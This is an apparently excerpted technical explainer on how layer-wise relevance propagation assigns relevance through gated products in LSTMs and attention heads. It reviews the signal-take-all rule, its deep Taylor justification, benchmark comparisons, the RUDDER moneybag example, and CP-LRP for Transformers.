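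Suppose a single input $x$ determines both the signal and the gate, with $z_s = x$ and $z_g = 2x$, and the signal has no tanh. At $x = 1$, the gate is 0.88 and the product is 0.88. The nearest root, $(z_g, z_s) = (2, 0)$, keeps the gate at 0.88 and removes the signal, but no value of $x$ produces that combination. The only root the input can reach is at $x = 0$, where the gate is 0.5. A first-order expansion there with $c = 1$ gives the signal 0.5 and the gate 0. The other 0.38 is in the higher-order terms because it comes from the gate opening wider while a signal is present. The nearest root assigns this joint part to the signal by holding the gate at its observed value.

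Real LSTMs have many inputs, which makes the problem milder. The sentiment model in the 2017 paper takes 60 numbers from the word vector and 60 from the previous output. With this many numbers, there is usually an input that sets one signal to zero without changing its gate, and deep Taylor decomposition allows a different root for each neuron. But the cell computes 240 weighted sums from those 120 numbers, so the sums can't all vary independently. An input found this way also may not resemble any actual word.

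A similar difficulty is that the derivation treats $c$ as constant, although it can change with the signal. In an LSTM with one memory cell whose output goes straight into the class score, the factor $c$ for the last cell input includes the output gate, which depends on the same word as that input, and the ratio $\tanh(c_T)/c_T$, which falls from 0.76 to 0.48 as the final cell state $c_T$ goes from 1 to 2. Moving the signal to zero changes $c_T$ and therefore $c$.

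### Is the nearest root the right reference?

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the framework offers no principled way to choose roots. They prove that for rectifier networks, if the roots may depend on the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. If the roots are locally constant, the method reduces to a form of Gradient×Input. They also tested four common rules on a small random network with 1,000 inputs. Each rule placed some roots in regions where the network's slopes differ from those at the input, which makes the expansion invalid for those roots.

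Their proofs don't cover gated products, and the LSTM derivation is less open to this criticism in one respect. The gate's first-order term is zero at every root of the relevance model, because every root has $\tilde z_s = 0$. The choice of root affects only how much relevance the signal receives and how much remains in the higher-order terms.

The derivation is much more sensitive to whether one measures distance before or after the activation functions. It measures distance before them, in terms of $z_g$ and $z_s$, but one could just as well expand the product $g \cdot s$ in terms of $g$ and $s$ themselves. With a gate of 0.3, a signal of 0.8 and $c = 1$, the relevance is 0.24. The nearest point where the product is zero is now $(0, 0.8)$, because the gate is closer to zero than the signal is. The gate's term is 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24 and the signal's term is zero, so the gate receives all the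 relevance.

A sigmoid gate can't be exactly zero, but a gate of 0.001 is admissible and removes nearly all of the product. Before the activation functions, lowering the gate from 0.3 to 0.001 takes a change of about 6.1 in $z_g$, while removing the signal takes a change of only 1.1 in $z_s$. The result that the gate receives nothing therefore depends on the sigmoid's long tail and on the decision to measure distance before the activation functions.

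### Why a sigmoid signal breaks the derivation

In the LSTMs whose cell input also comes out of a sigmoid, the relevance model is

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g) \cdot \sigma(z_s) \cdot c,$$

which is positive everywhere and has no root. It approaches zero when either weighted sum becomes very negative. Exchanging $z_g$ and $z_s$ leaves the formula unchanged, so nothing in it favors one factor over the other. This is why Arras and colleagues suggest a different rule here, and it means that their argument for the standard LSTM depends on the difference between the two activation functions. The purpose of the gate is the same in both designs.

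### When neither factor is plainly a gate

Some products have two factors of the same kind, such as the product of queries and keys in attention. If both factors are plain numbers $a$ and $b$ that can be positive, negative or zero, the relevance model is $a \cdot b \cdot c$, and setting either factor to zero gives a root. The nearest root zeroes the factor with the smaller absolute value, so that factor receives all the relevance. If $b = 3$, for example, all the relevance goes to $a$ when $a = 2$ and to $b$ when $a = 3.1$.

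The result also depends on units. Suppose the network's weights change so that $a$ becomes ten times as large and $b$ a tenth as large. The factors are now 20 and 0.3. Their product is still 6 and the network computes the same function, but all the relevance moves from $a$ to $b$. That makes the rule hard to defend, and nobody in this literature proposes it.

Deep Taylor decomposition has also led researchers to different rules. Of the four rules Arras and colleagues compared, they list only signal-take-all as following from it. According to You and colleagues, AttnLRP, a 2024 variant of LRP for Transformers, uses the same framework to give each factor half the relevance, including when the factors are queries and keys.

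The analyst must choose one factor as the gate to apply the signal-take-all rule to such a product. Suppose that in the phrase "very good" the word "very" determines $a = 2$ and "good" determines $b = 3$, and that the product has relevance 6. If the analyst calls $a$ the gate, "good" receives 6 and "very" receives 0. If the analyst calls $b$ the gate, "very" receives 6 and "good" receives 0. Both explanations conserve relevance and describe the same prediction by the same network. The analyst may prefer the first because "very" modifies "good", but that preference rests on knowledge of English rather than of the network.

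Even in a standard LSTM, the label depends partly on how one writes the computation. A sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \tanh(z/2)$, so the gated product is also

$$g \cdot s = \tfrac12\, s + \tfrac12 \tanh(z_g/2) \cdot s.$$

With $z_g = 2$, the first term makes up 57% of the total and depends only on the signal. The other 43% is a product in which both factors can come from a tanh, so the activation function no longer identifies a gate. Dividing that product equally between its factors would give the gate about 22% of the relevance, even though the network's output is unchanged for every input.

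## How well did the rule explain recurrent networks?

### The 2017 sentiment study

The first test of the signal-take-all rule used a network that other researchers had trained. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras and her co-workers explained the predictions of a bidirectional LSTM on 2,210 test sentences from film reviews. The network sorts sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. It chose the right class for 46.3% of the test sentences, and its accuracy was 82.9% when it only had to tell positive from negative sentences.

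They compared LRP with squared gradients, the squared derivatives of the class score with respect to the input. Squared gradients measure how strongly the score reacts to a small change in a word's vector. They can't be negative, so they don't show whether a word supports a class or counts against it. In sentences whose true class was "very negative", squared gradients gave fairly high relevance to "thrilling" and "must-see", while LRP gave both words negative relevance.

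The difference also appeared when the researchers ranked all the words in the test sentences by their relevance for "very positive". The top ten for squared gradients included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully". LRP's top ten included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", but also "wall" and "screen". Its bottom ten included "forgettable" and "shame".

LRP's treatment of negation depended on the words that followed. For the class "very negative", "n't" had negative relevance before "waste" and positive relevance before "worth". Arras and colleagues later averaged relevance over many phrases. In 213 phrases of the type "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. In 347 phrases of the type "very good", the intensifier averaged 1.1 and the adjective 4.5. The rule gives gates no relevance, so at least part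 of the effect of words like "not" and "very" evidently reached the signals.

In the word-deletion test on 1,849 of these sentences, deleting the words with the highest LRP relevance lowered accuracy faster than deleting words by squared gradients or at random. For sentences that the network had misclassified, deleting the words with the lowest LRP relevance raised accuracy fastest. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion here, because the words with the lowest squared gradients have little influence of any kind. A method without negative relevance was unlikely to do well on this half of the test, so the comparison provides little evidence of how LRP would perform against a stronger method.

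In sentences of at least 19 words, most of the relevance fell in the second half, except for the class "neutral". Arras and her co-workers suggest that this is because reviewers tend to put their judgment at the end. The result also suggests that fading through the forget gates was not the main influence, because one of the two LSTMs reads backward and finishes at the start of the sentence, so strong fading would have concentrated relevance at both ends.

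### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Nobody knows the true relevance of "charm" in a trained network, so Arras and colleagues also gave LSTMs a task with a known answer. Each input was a sequence of pairs of numbers. In most pairs, the first entry was a random number the network should ignore and the second was zero. In two pairs, at random positions, the first entry was zero and the second was a number the network should use.

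Fifty LSTMs learned to add the two relevant numbers in a sequence, and another fifty learned to subtract the second from the first. Each had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. They trained on sequences of 4 to 10 pairs, and the researchers tested the explanations on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 pairs.

If the network computes 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, the first number should receive a relevance of 0.7, the second −0.9 and everything else zero. Across many sequences, the correlation between a number's relevance and its value should be 100% for the first number and −100% for the second. For addition, both should be 100%.

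The comparison included occlusion and contextual decomposition. Occlusion computes leave-one-out scores by setting one input vector to zero. Contextual decomposition, a method for LSTMs, splits the network's state into a part due to a chosen word and a part due to everything else. All values below are percentages averaged over the 50 networks.

| Method | Addition, first number | Addition, second number | Subtraction, first number | Subtraction, second number | Subtraction, share of relevance on the two numbers |
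|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 99.995 | 99.995 | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient×Input | 99.96 | 99.95 | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.997 | 99.997 | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |
| Equal-split | 29.0 | 51.5 | 7.7 | −28.9 | 42.3 |
| Absolute-value | 7.0 | 12.4 | 1.2 | −23.0 | 15.1 |
| Proportional | 0.8 | 10.1 | 3.1 | −8.4 | 15.0 |

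The other three product rules failed even at addition. On subtraction, the proportional and absolute-value rules placed about 15% of the relevance on the two numbers that mattered. Spreading relevance evenly over the whole sequence would give about the same share to any two of its 13 or 14 pairs.

Subtraction is a harder test than addition because order matters. The cell only has to accumulate the numbers as they arrive to add them, but to subtract, it has to count the first number positively and the second negatively, even though it reads both through the same weights.

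A single cell can do this if its gates respond to the arrival of a number that counts. While the cell reads numbers to ignore, the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays closed, so the memory doesn't change. When a number that counts arrives, the forget gate closes, the input gate opens, and the cell stores the new number minus its own previous output. With 0.7 and then 0.9, the memory is first 0.7 and then 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The output layer multiplies this by −1, which gives −0.2. (Small weights can keep tanh nearly linear, so its curvature doesn't matter here.)

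The signal-take-all rule recovers the right answer from this circuit. The relevance of −0.2 goes through the output gate's product to the memory and then to the cell input, which is the sum of 0.9 and −0.7. The epsilon rule gives

$$R_{\text{second}} = \frac{0.9}{0.2}\cdot(-0.2) = -0.9, \qquad R_{\text{previous output}} = \frac{-0.7}{0.2}\cdot(-0.2) = 0.7,$$

and the 0.7 travels back through the previous output to the first number. Under the equal-split rule, each product on the way would halve the signal's share. Even if the two numbers were next to each other at the end of the sequence, the signals would pass only −0.225 to the second number and 0.044 to the first. The gates would send their own shares back through other weights.

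The circuit also shows how occlusion can go wrong. Removing the first number changes the output from −0.2 to −0.9, which gives the correct leave-one-out score of 0.7. If we remove the second, the memory still holds 0.7 and the output is −0.7, so the second number scores +0.5 instead of −0.9. The trained networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 99.0% for the first number and −69.0% for the second. Arras and colleagues explain that the networks were trained only on pairs of numbers, so they never learned to handle a single one. They suspect that contextual decomposition failed because it approximates activation functions with straight lines, which is inaccurate for gates that are almost fully open or closed.

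Gradient×Input did nearly as well as signal-take-all, although it counts every product twice. This is probably again because the gates were almost fully open or closed. A sigmoid is nearly flat at those extremes, so almost none of the surplus relevance passes through the gate to the inputs. The two methods would differ more with half-open gates.

The task favors the signal-take-all rule because the numbers travel through the cell input, which is a signal, while the gates only detect when a number arrives. The result depends on this detection, but the expected answer assigns it no relevance. An older version of the task used separate markers to show which numbers to add. Arras and colleagues left the markers out because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should receive. This makes the test unambiguous but removes the inputs most likely to act through a gate. Arras and colleagues report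 that signal-take-all did worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells, possibly because the gates then also carried the numbers' values. They regard the test as a minimum requirement and don't claim that passing it shows a method can explain any LSTM.

### Removing words from sentences

In sentiment analysis, the network learns which information to pass through its gates. Arras and colleagues repeated the word-deletion test with the same network and the same 1,849 sentences, but with more methods and up to three words removed from each sentence. They scaled the change in accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and occlusion scored 100. This version of occlusion measures the drop in the class's probability, which is close to what the test measures. A second version used the raw class score, the quantity that LRP explains.

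| Method | Correctly classified sentences, most relevant words removed first | Misclassified sentences, least relevant words removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, class probability | 100 | 100 |
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, raw class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient×Input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradients | 35 | −18 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
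| Equal-split | −3 | 3 |

The signal-take-all rule matched raw-score occlusion on both halves of the test, so its score of 49 on misclassified sentences is due more to the raw class score than to the rule. Removing words that support the wrong class helps correct a misclassified sentence, but the raw score of the true class doesn't reflect that support. A probability does, because it depends on the scores of all five classes.

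The test can't distinguish signal-take-all from contextual decomposition, because the standard deviations for the correctly classified sentences are as high as 16 points. But LRP is much faster, since contextual decomposition, like occlusion, needs a separate run of the network for each word.

The absolute-value and equal-split rules did no better than deleting words at random. The proportional rule did slightly better, but in Arras and colleagues' version of the test, with up to five deletions, all three were close to random. The equal-split rule probably did poorly in part because it repeatedly halves relevance at the forget gates, and the relevance passed back through the gates evidently doesn't make up for this.

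### Finding the subject of a verb

*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tests explanations without deleting words. In its main grammatical test, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the answer depends on "children", even though "telescope" is closer to the verb. An explanation scores a hit if it gives the subject more relevance than any other word.

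They also used hybrid documents, made by shuffling sentences from different texts and joining ten at a time. Here the most relevant word for the predicted class should come from a text of that class. For a third test, they used newsgroup posts in which people had marked the relevant words.

Their LRP treated each gate as a weight that changes from one time step to the next, which is the signal-take-all rule. They used the same rule in DeepLIFT, a method similar to LRP that explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input. The percentages of hits for the LSTMs were as follows.

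| Method | Subject of the verb | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Words marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with signal-take-all | 86 | 91 | 79 | 74 |
| DeepLIFT with signal-take-all | 85 | 94 | 78 | 70 |
| Occlusion of single words | 86 | 74 | 60 | 19 |
| Gradient×Input | 73 | 81 | 59 | 14 |
| Random word | 27 | 70 | 22 | 6 |

The subject test scores cover sentences in which the network predicted the verb correctly. Always choosing the word before the verb would find the subject in 66% of them, so Gradient×Input's 73% is a weak result. An older method that decomposes the LSTM's memory cell also reached 86%, but it did worse on other architectures. LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent methods across tasks and networks.

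The test has the advantage of leaving the sentence unaltered, but it assumes that the network relies on the subject. Poerner and colleagues give the counterexample "few if any events in history", where "few" also indicates a plural. They argue that such exceptions make the absolute scores less reliable, but that the scores can still be used to compare methods.

### The dispute over plain gradients

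Marco Ancona and co-workers had judged LRP and DeepLIFT less favorably on LSTMs. In a 2017 version of their study, which Poerner and colleagues describe, they deleted words from texts that an LSTM had classified by sentiment. Occlusion and gradient-based methods tied for first place, ahead of LRP and DeepLIFT.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and co-workers tested an LSTM with 64 units on film reviews of up to 500 words. They removed random sets of words and checked whether the total relevance of each set matched the change in the output. DeepLIFT had agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, on networks without products, but the two no longer agreed on the LSTM. They advised against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks that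 multiply inputs.

Their versions of LRP and DeepLIFT used ordinary gradients for the products, which double the relevance at each product. Arras and colleagues therefore rejected the results as evidence about LRP.

Ancona and co-workers acknowledged that LRP can work on LSTMs with an adjusted rule for products. They wanted to compute every method by changing only the slopes of the activation functions in ordinary gradient software, and their remaining objection was that the adjusted rule did not fit this scheme.

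DeepLIFT is the most informative case because both groups tried it on LSTMs. It failed with ordinary gradients at the products and matched LRP when the gates were treated as weights. The groups used different networks and tests, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the treatment of products matters more than the other differences between LRP and DeepLIFT.

### What the explanations revealed about grammar

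By 2020 the rule had become a tool for studying LSTMs. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, used it to test whether a language model matches verbs with their subjects or relies on accidental patterns. The model had two LSTM layers of 650 units. Hao started LRP from the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verb forms, so the relevances showed which words favored one form over the other.

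The subject had the largest relevance, ignoring signs, in 65% of simple sentences such as "The senators laugh". Only two words precede the verb in these sentences, so a random choice would find the subject half the time. The figure fell to 32% when a phrase such as "in front of the ministers" came between subject and verb, and to 16% for sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh". Across sentence types, the correlation between this percentage and the model's accuracy was 0.65. Hao concluded that the model usually does identify the subject, but can't handle sentences like the one about the officers, where its accuracy was only 69%.

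The model could choose the right verb form even when the subject did not have the largest relevance. In sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the subject had the largest relevance only 25% of the time, yet the model was correct in 99% of cases. Much of the relevance went to the first verb and to "and". Hao interprets this as the model copying the grammatical number of the first verb, which works because both verbs share a subject.

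The word "the" also received a lot of relevance, often as much as the noun after it, although "the" has the same form in the singular and the plural. Its relevance tended to have the opposite sign to the noun's, with a correlation of −0.73. Hao suggests that the article adjusts the strength of the noun's contribution. The pattern could also be an artifact of LRP, and there is no easy way to tell with a trained network.

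### Networks built by hand

*Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that their computation was known in advance. The paper tested LRP, again using the signal-take-all rule for gates, along with occlusion and three gradient-based methods. All five methods produced wrong explanations for at least some of the networks.

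LRP did best on a network that reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. LRP gave the matching opening bracket the most relevance, and no other method produced reasonable explanations. The gradient-based methods returned only zeros because the cell input's tanh was flat at the values it received. LRP passes relevance through a tanh unchanged, so the flatness did not affect it.

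A second network counts letters, adding a fixed amount to its memory for every "a" and subtracting the same amount for every "b". For the string "aabbb", LRP assigned relevance only to the last "b". The first four letters cancel, leaving the memory at zero, and the epsilon rule passes no relevance back to a memory of zero. Hao repeated the test with gates slightly less than fully open. When the average memory after letters that cancel was about −0.009, LRP assigned no relevance to 0.2% of these canceling stretches. When it was about −0.000003, much smaller in magnitude than the stabilizer of 0.001, LRP assigned no relevance to 99.8% of them. This failure comes from the epsilon rule and its stabilizer, so a different rule for products would not prevent it.

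The other two networks detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The first stores its current state together with the latest letter and clears its memory at every step. LRP gave relevance only to the last letter of the string, and removing letters in order of relevance worked no better than removing them at random. The second network keeps a counter for completed pairs. For "acb", LRP gave all the relevance to the "b" and none to the "a", although the pair needs both. The "b" raises the counter, while the "a" only makes it possible for a later "b" to do so.

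## What does the rule miss when information passes through a gate?

Hao set the weights of the letter-pair counter by hand, but an LSTM can also learn to let one event open the gate for another. Arras and colleagues found such a case in a simple game where an agent had to pick up a moneybag before any coins counted. The signal-take-all rule gave the moneybag no relevance.

### Redistributing a delayed reward

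The game comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Learning is slow when the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. *Blog post to RUDDER*, by ml-jku, the group that developed the RUDDER method, gives the example of an agent that needs a key to open the door to a treasure. Only the treasure brings a reward, but getting the key makes the treasure more likely. An agent that received some reward for the key straight away would learn faster.

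RUDDER moves the reward to such events. An LSTM reads the states and actions of a whole episode, meaning one round of the game, and learns to predict the return, which is the total reward. An explanation method then divides the predicted return among the time steps. If step $t$ contributes $h_t$ and the actual return is $G$, the new reward for that step is

$$r_t = G \cdot \frac{h_t}{\sum_\tau h_\tau}.$$

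These rewards replace the original ones, so a step with zero relevance earns nothing.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same when the redistributed rewards replace the delayed one, so a poor division would not teach the agent the wrong goal. If the explanation misses the key, the agent can still learn the key's value from the rewards that follow, but the delay that RUDDER was meant to remove remains for that event.

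The method works with any explanation technique that divides up the return. For the Atari games Bowling and Venture, Arjona-Medina and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which needs no rule for products. They used LRP for a smaller task in which an agent charges and discharges a system. Discharging the system when it is charged earns 10, paid only at the end of the episode, while discharging it when it is empty earns 1 immediately. For the LSTM in this task, they assumed, among other things, that gates receive zero relevance, as in the 2017 sentiment paper, instead of using the proportional split they prefer.

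RUDDER learned this task from far fewer observations than three standard methods, and its advantage grew exponentially with the delay. But the task is easy for the signal-take-all rule. When the agent discharges the system, the input shows whether it is charged, so the LSTM doesn't need a gate to remember this.

### The moneybag experiment

In Arras and colleagues' game, the agent moves left or right along a line. Only coins collected after the moneybag earn a reward, and the whole reward comes at the end. At each step the LSTM received four yes-or-no inputs, one each for the moneybag, a coin, a move left, and a move right.

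The LSTM had simplified memory cells with an input gate but no forget gate or output gate:

$$z_t = a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad i_t = \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i),$$

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t).$$

The constants $a_g$ and $a_h$ set the ranges of the cell input and the output. The cell input $z_t$ depends only on the current input, and the gate $i_t$ depends only on the previous outputs. The gate is therefore the main way the moneybag can change the value of a later coin.

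The trained network used this route. It stored the moneybag in memory and used that memory to open the input gate of a coin counter. Under the signal-take-all rule, the coins received relevance but the moneybag did not. Under the equal-split and proportional rules, the moneybag and the actions that led to it also received relevance. Coins collected without the moneybag received none, which is correct because they earned nothing.

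The evidence consists of example episodes, which Arras and colleagues used to show how the product rule changes the redistributed reward. They did not test whether an agent learned faster with one rule than with another. The design also favors the sharing rules, because the cell input receives nothing from earlier steps. In a standard LSTM, the cell input also receives the previous output, so the moneybag could have received some relevance through it.

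### A small version with numbers

Two memory cells are enough to reproduce the failure. One is a flag that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the moneybag. The other is a counter whose cell input is 1 for a coin and 0 otherwise. The counter's input gate opens only if the flag was 1 at the previous step. The prediction is the counter's final value. With the gates rounded to 0 or 1 and the tanh left out, an episode of four steps looks like this:

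| Step | Event | Flag after the step | Counter's input gate | Counter's cell input | Counter after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Moneybag | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The prediction is 2, and each of the two late coins added 1 · 1 = 1 to the counter. The epsilon rule therefore gives each of these products a relevance of 1. The signal-take-all rule passes all of that relevance to the coins.

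Under the equal-split rule, each late coin keeps 0.5 and the gate receives 0.5. Suppose the gate passes its whole share to the flag that opened it. The flag then receives a relevance of 1 from the two steps. But the flag's value is the product of a cell input and an input gate, so the moneybag receives only 0.5 and the flag's own input gate receives the other 0.5. That gate was open before anything was in memory, so only its bias can have opened it, and the relevance stays with the bias.

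| Method | Early coin | Moneybag | Two late coins | Left in the flag's gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal-split | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 2 | 2 | – | 4 |

The proportional rule gives the same result as the equal-split rule here because both factors are 1 in every product that holds relevance.

Removing the moneybag would lower the prediction from 2 to 0, so by its leave-one-out score the moneybag matters as much as both late coins together. The signal-take-all explanation omits the moneybag, but its input scores still add up to exactly 2, so a conservation check would not reveal the omission.

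The sharing rules do assign relevance to the moneybag, but the amount is hard to justify. Suppose the counter's gate computes $\sigma(10 \cdot \text{flag} - 5)$, which is 0.007 before the moneybag and 0.993 after it. The example above ignored the bias of −5. With the bias included, the weighted sum after the moneybag is 10 − 5 = 5, so the epsilon rule assigns the flag 10/5 = 2 times the gate's relevance. The moneybag then receives 1 instead of 0.5, and the bias receives −0.5.

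The proportional rule also depends on scale. If a coin's cell input were 3 instead of 1, and the output layer divided the counter by 3, the prediction would still be 2. But the gate would receive a quarter of each product's relevance instead of half, and the moneybag's relevance would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 (again ignoring the bias).

Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that LRP has another drawback for this purpose, because the reward it assigns to an event depends on what happens later. With only one late coin, the equal-split rule would give the moneybag 0.25 instead of 0.5, although picking it up was just as good a move.

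ml-jku prefers a method that avoids the problem of products altogether. The LSTM predicts the final return at every step, and each step receives the change in that prediction. Suppose the agent finds the moneybag in half of all episodes and then always collects two coins. The expected return is 1 at the start and 2 once the agent has the moneybag, so the moneybag receives 1. The late coins receive nothing because the prediction already included them. This is useful for training an agent, but it would be a strange answer to the question of which coins earned the reward.

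### Why sharing works better in the redesigned cell

The equal-split and proportional rules had done badly on ordinary LSTMs in arithmetic and sentiment analysis. The cell in the moneybag experiment removes several of the causes of those poor results.

The first change fixes the forget gate at 1, so the memory is the sum of everything the cell has added. The equal-split rule then no longer halves the relevance at every time step. Each cell input receives half of its contribution, however early it came, because the input gate is the only gate on its path.

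The cell input is also always positive, because it comes from a scaled sigmoid instead of a tanh. The proportional rule therefore no longer gives one of the factors relevance of the wrong sign. Contributions to the memory can't cancel, which keeps the epsilon rule stable. But the main mathematical argument for the signal-take-all rule no longer applies, because it requires a signal that can be zero.

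Finally, the input gate is not connected to the current input. An event receives relevance through the cell input for what it wrote into memory, and the gate's share of the relevance goes to earlier steps. The moneybag and the moves that led to it can therefore receive relevance from coins collected later.

An always-positive cell input makes the memory grow even when nothing relevant happens. Arras and colleagues call this drift and counter it with negative biases. If $a_g$ is 4 and both biases are zero, a step with no input and no previous output adds 4 · 0.5 · 0.5 = 1 to the memory. With a bias of −5 for the cell input and −4 for the gate, the same step adds about 0.0005.

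The redesign also traps some relevance in the cell, particularly in the input gate at the first time step. The gate has no previous output to use at that step, so its value comes entirely from its bias, and its relevance can't be passed back to any input. Arras and colleagues describe the trapped amount as small, but in the two-cell example it is a quarter of the total because the path back to the moneybag is so short. In RUDDER, trapped relevance is a part of the predicted return that isn't assigned to any event.

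The other drawback is that the network may need more memory cells to solve the same problem. For example, the one-cell circuit for subtraction relied on a forget gate that closed and a cell input that subtracted the previous output. The redesigned cell can do neither. Arras and colleagues expect that networks of such cells could solve the same problems as standard LSTMs, but left closer study to future work.

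### When gates store the numbers

In the moneybag game, the gate carries a yes-or-no fact. A gate can also carry a quantity, and Arras and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is why the rule does worse on arithmetic with more memory cells.

A network that has to remember the number 0.8 can keep the cell input at a constant 0.5, set by a bias, and open the input gate to 0.8. The product is 0.4, and the output layer doubles it to recover 0.8. For the number 0.6, the gate opens to 0.6 and the product is 0.3. Only the gate carries information about the number, because the cell input is always the same. The signal-take-all rule nevertheless sends all the relevance to the cell input and from there to the bias, so the number receives none.

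A gate can't be negative, so it can't store a signed number this way without the signal. This fits Arras and colleagues' remark that the same problem can occur in addition tasks if all the numbers are positive. Their own addition task used both positive and negative numbers.

The problem is more serious than the moneybag problem because it contradicts the rule's premise that gates control information but don't carry it. Arras and colleagues propose either changing the architecture so that gates can't store inputs or using a different rule for products.

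### What passed through, and why the gate was open

The signal-take-all rule explains the network as if its gates were fixed at the values they had for this particular input. In the moneybag example, the gates are 0 at the first two steps and 1 at the last two. With those values fixed, the prediction is

$$0 \cdot z_1 + 0 \cdot z_2 + 1 \cdot z_3 + 1 \cdot z_4 = z_3 + z_4,$$

where $z_t$ is the counter's cell input. The moneybag does not appear in this formula. As an account of what the counter added up, the explanation is exactly right: each late coin contributed 1 and the early coin contributed 0. But it doesn't explain why the late coins counted and the early one did not.

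A small change in the input can alter a product in two ways:

$$\Delta(g \cdot s) \approx g\,\Delta s + s\,\Delta g.$$

Under the signal-take-all rule, an input can receive relevance only if it acts through the first term, by changing the signal. The moneybag acts only through the second term, so it receives none. Most inputs in a standard LSTM feed both the gates and the cell input, so they usually receive some relevance, but that relevance leaves out any effect they had by opening or closing gates. For example, the relevance of "not" in the sentiment study doesn't show how much of the word's effect went through gates.

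One way to recover the missing part is to start a second LRP pass at the gate's own weighted sum. In the example, a pass from the counter's gate at step 3 leads to the flag and then to the moneybag. The result is a separate explanation with its own total, not a larger share of the first. This is practical for one gate of interest but not for every gate, since an LSTM with 60 memory cells computes 3,600 gate values when it reads a 20-word sentence.

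## How does holding attention weights fixed apply the same rule to Transformers?

An attention weight scales a value vector much as an LSTM gate scales a signal, so fixing the gates at their observed values has a direct counterpart in Transformers. Ali and colleagues proposed it in 2022, treating every attention weight as a constant and passing relevance only through the value vectors. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation. It is still used, for example in *HiLRP*, which applies it as the attention rule for a wide range of image Transformers.

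### The attention head as a gated sum

Take one entry $p$ of a head's output at position $j$:

$$y_{jp} = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_{ip}.$$

This has the same form as the LSTM's memory update, which adds a gated old memory to a gated new input, so the backward pass has the same two steps. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of $y_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum in proportion to their values. Each term is a product, and the signal-take-all rule gives its whole share to the value and nothing to the attention weight. A token's value vector can feed many positions, so it adds up what it receives from all of them. Without the stabilizer, the result is

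$$R(v_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ji}\, v_{ip}}{y_{jp}}\, R(y_{jp}), \qquad R(\alpha_{ji}) = 0.$$

Ali and colleagues derive this formula in one step. They treat the attention weights as constants, which makes the head a linear layer with weights $\alpha_{ji}$, and apply the epsilon rule to that layer. They note that earlier work had used the same strategy for LSTMs and justified it theoretically. Arras and colleagues (2025) state that treating attention weights as constants is equivalent to the signal-take-all rule.

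The original formula uses token vectors where the one above uses value vectors, because Ali and colleagues treat multiplication by the value matrix as a separate linear layer applied afterward. The order doesn't affect the tokens' relevance as long as the stabilizer is zero.

Queries and keys affect the output only through the attention weights, so they receive zero relevance. As You and colleagues point out, the method then needs no rule for the softmax, because no relevance reaches it. The product of queries and keys needs no rule for the same reason. A standard attention layer has four weight matrices of equal size, for queries, keys, values and the output. The query and key matrices never carry relevance, so half of the layer's weights are excluded, compared with three quarters in an LSTM cell.

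Attention weights come from a softmax instead of a sigmoid, but with only two positions, the first weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the two match scores. The deep Taylor argument for the LSTM also applies to attention, because a softmax never reaches exactly zero, while a value can. The linear approximation is exact, as it was for the forget gate, because the value doesn't pass through a tanh before it is multiplied by the weight. The argument has the same main weakness as before, since a token's key and value come from the same vector and can't vary independently.

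### Two tokens with numbers

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and each value vector has a single entry, 2 for the first token and −1 for the second. The output is

$$0.75 \cdot 2 + 0.25 \cdot (-1) = 1.5 - 0.25 = 1.25.$$

If the output's relevance is 1.25, the first token receives 1.5 and the second −0.25. The query and the two keys receive none.

The weights still determine how much relevance each token receives, as gates do in an LSTM. If a different query made both weights 0.5, the output would be 0.5 and the tokens would receive 1 and −0.5.

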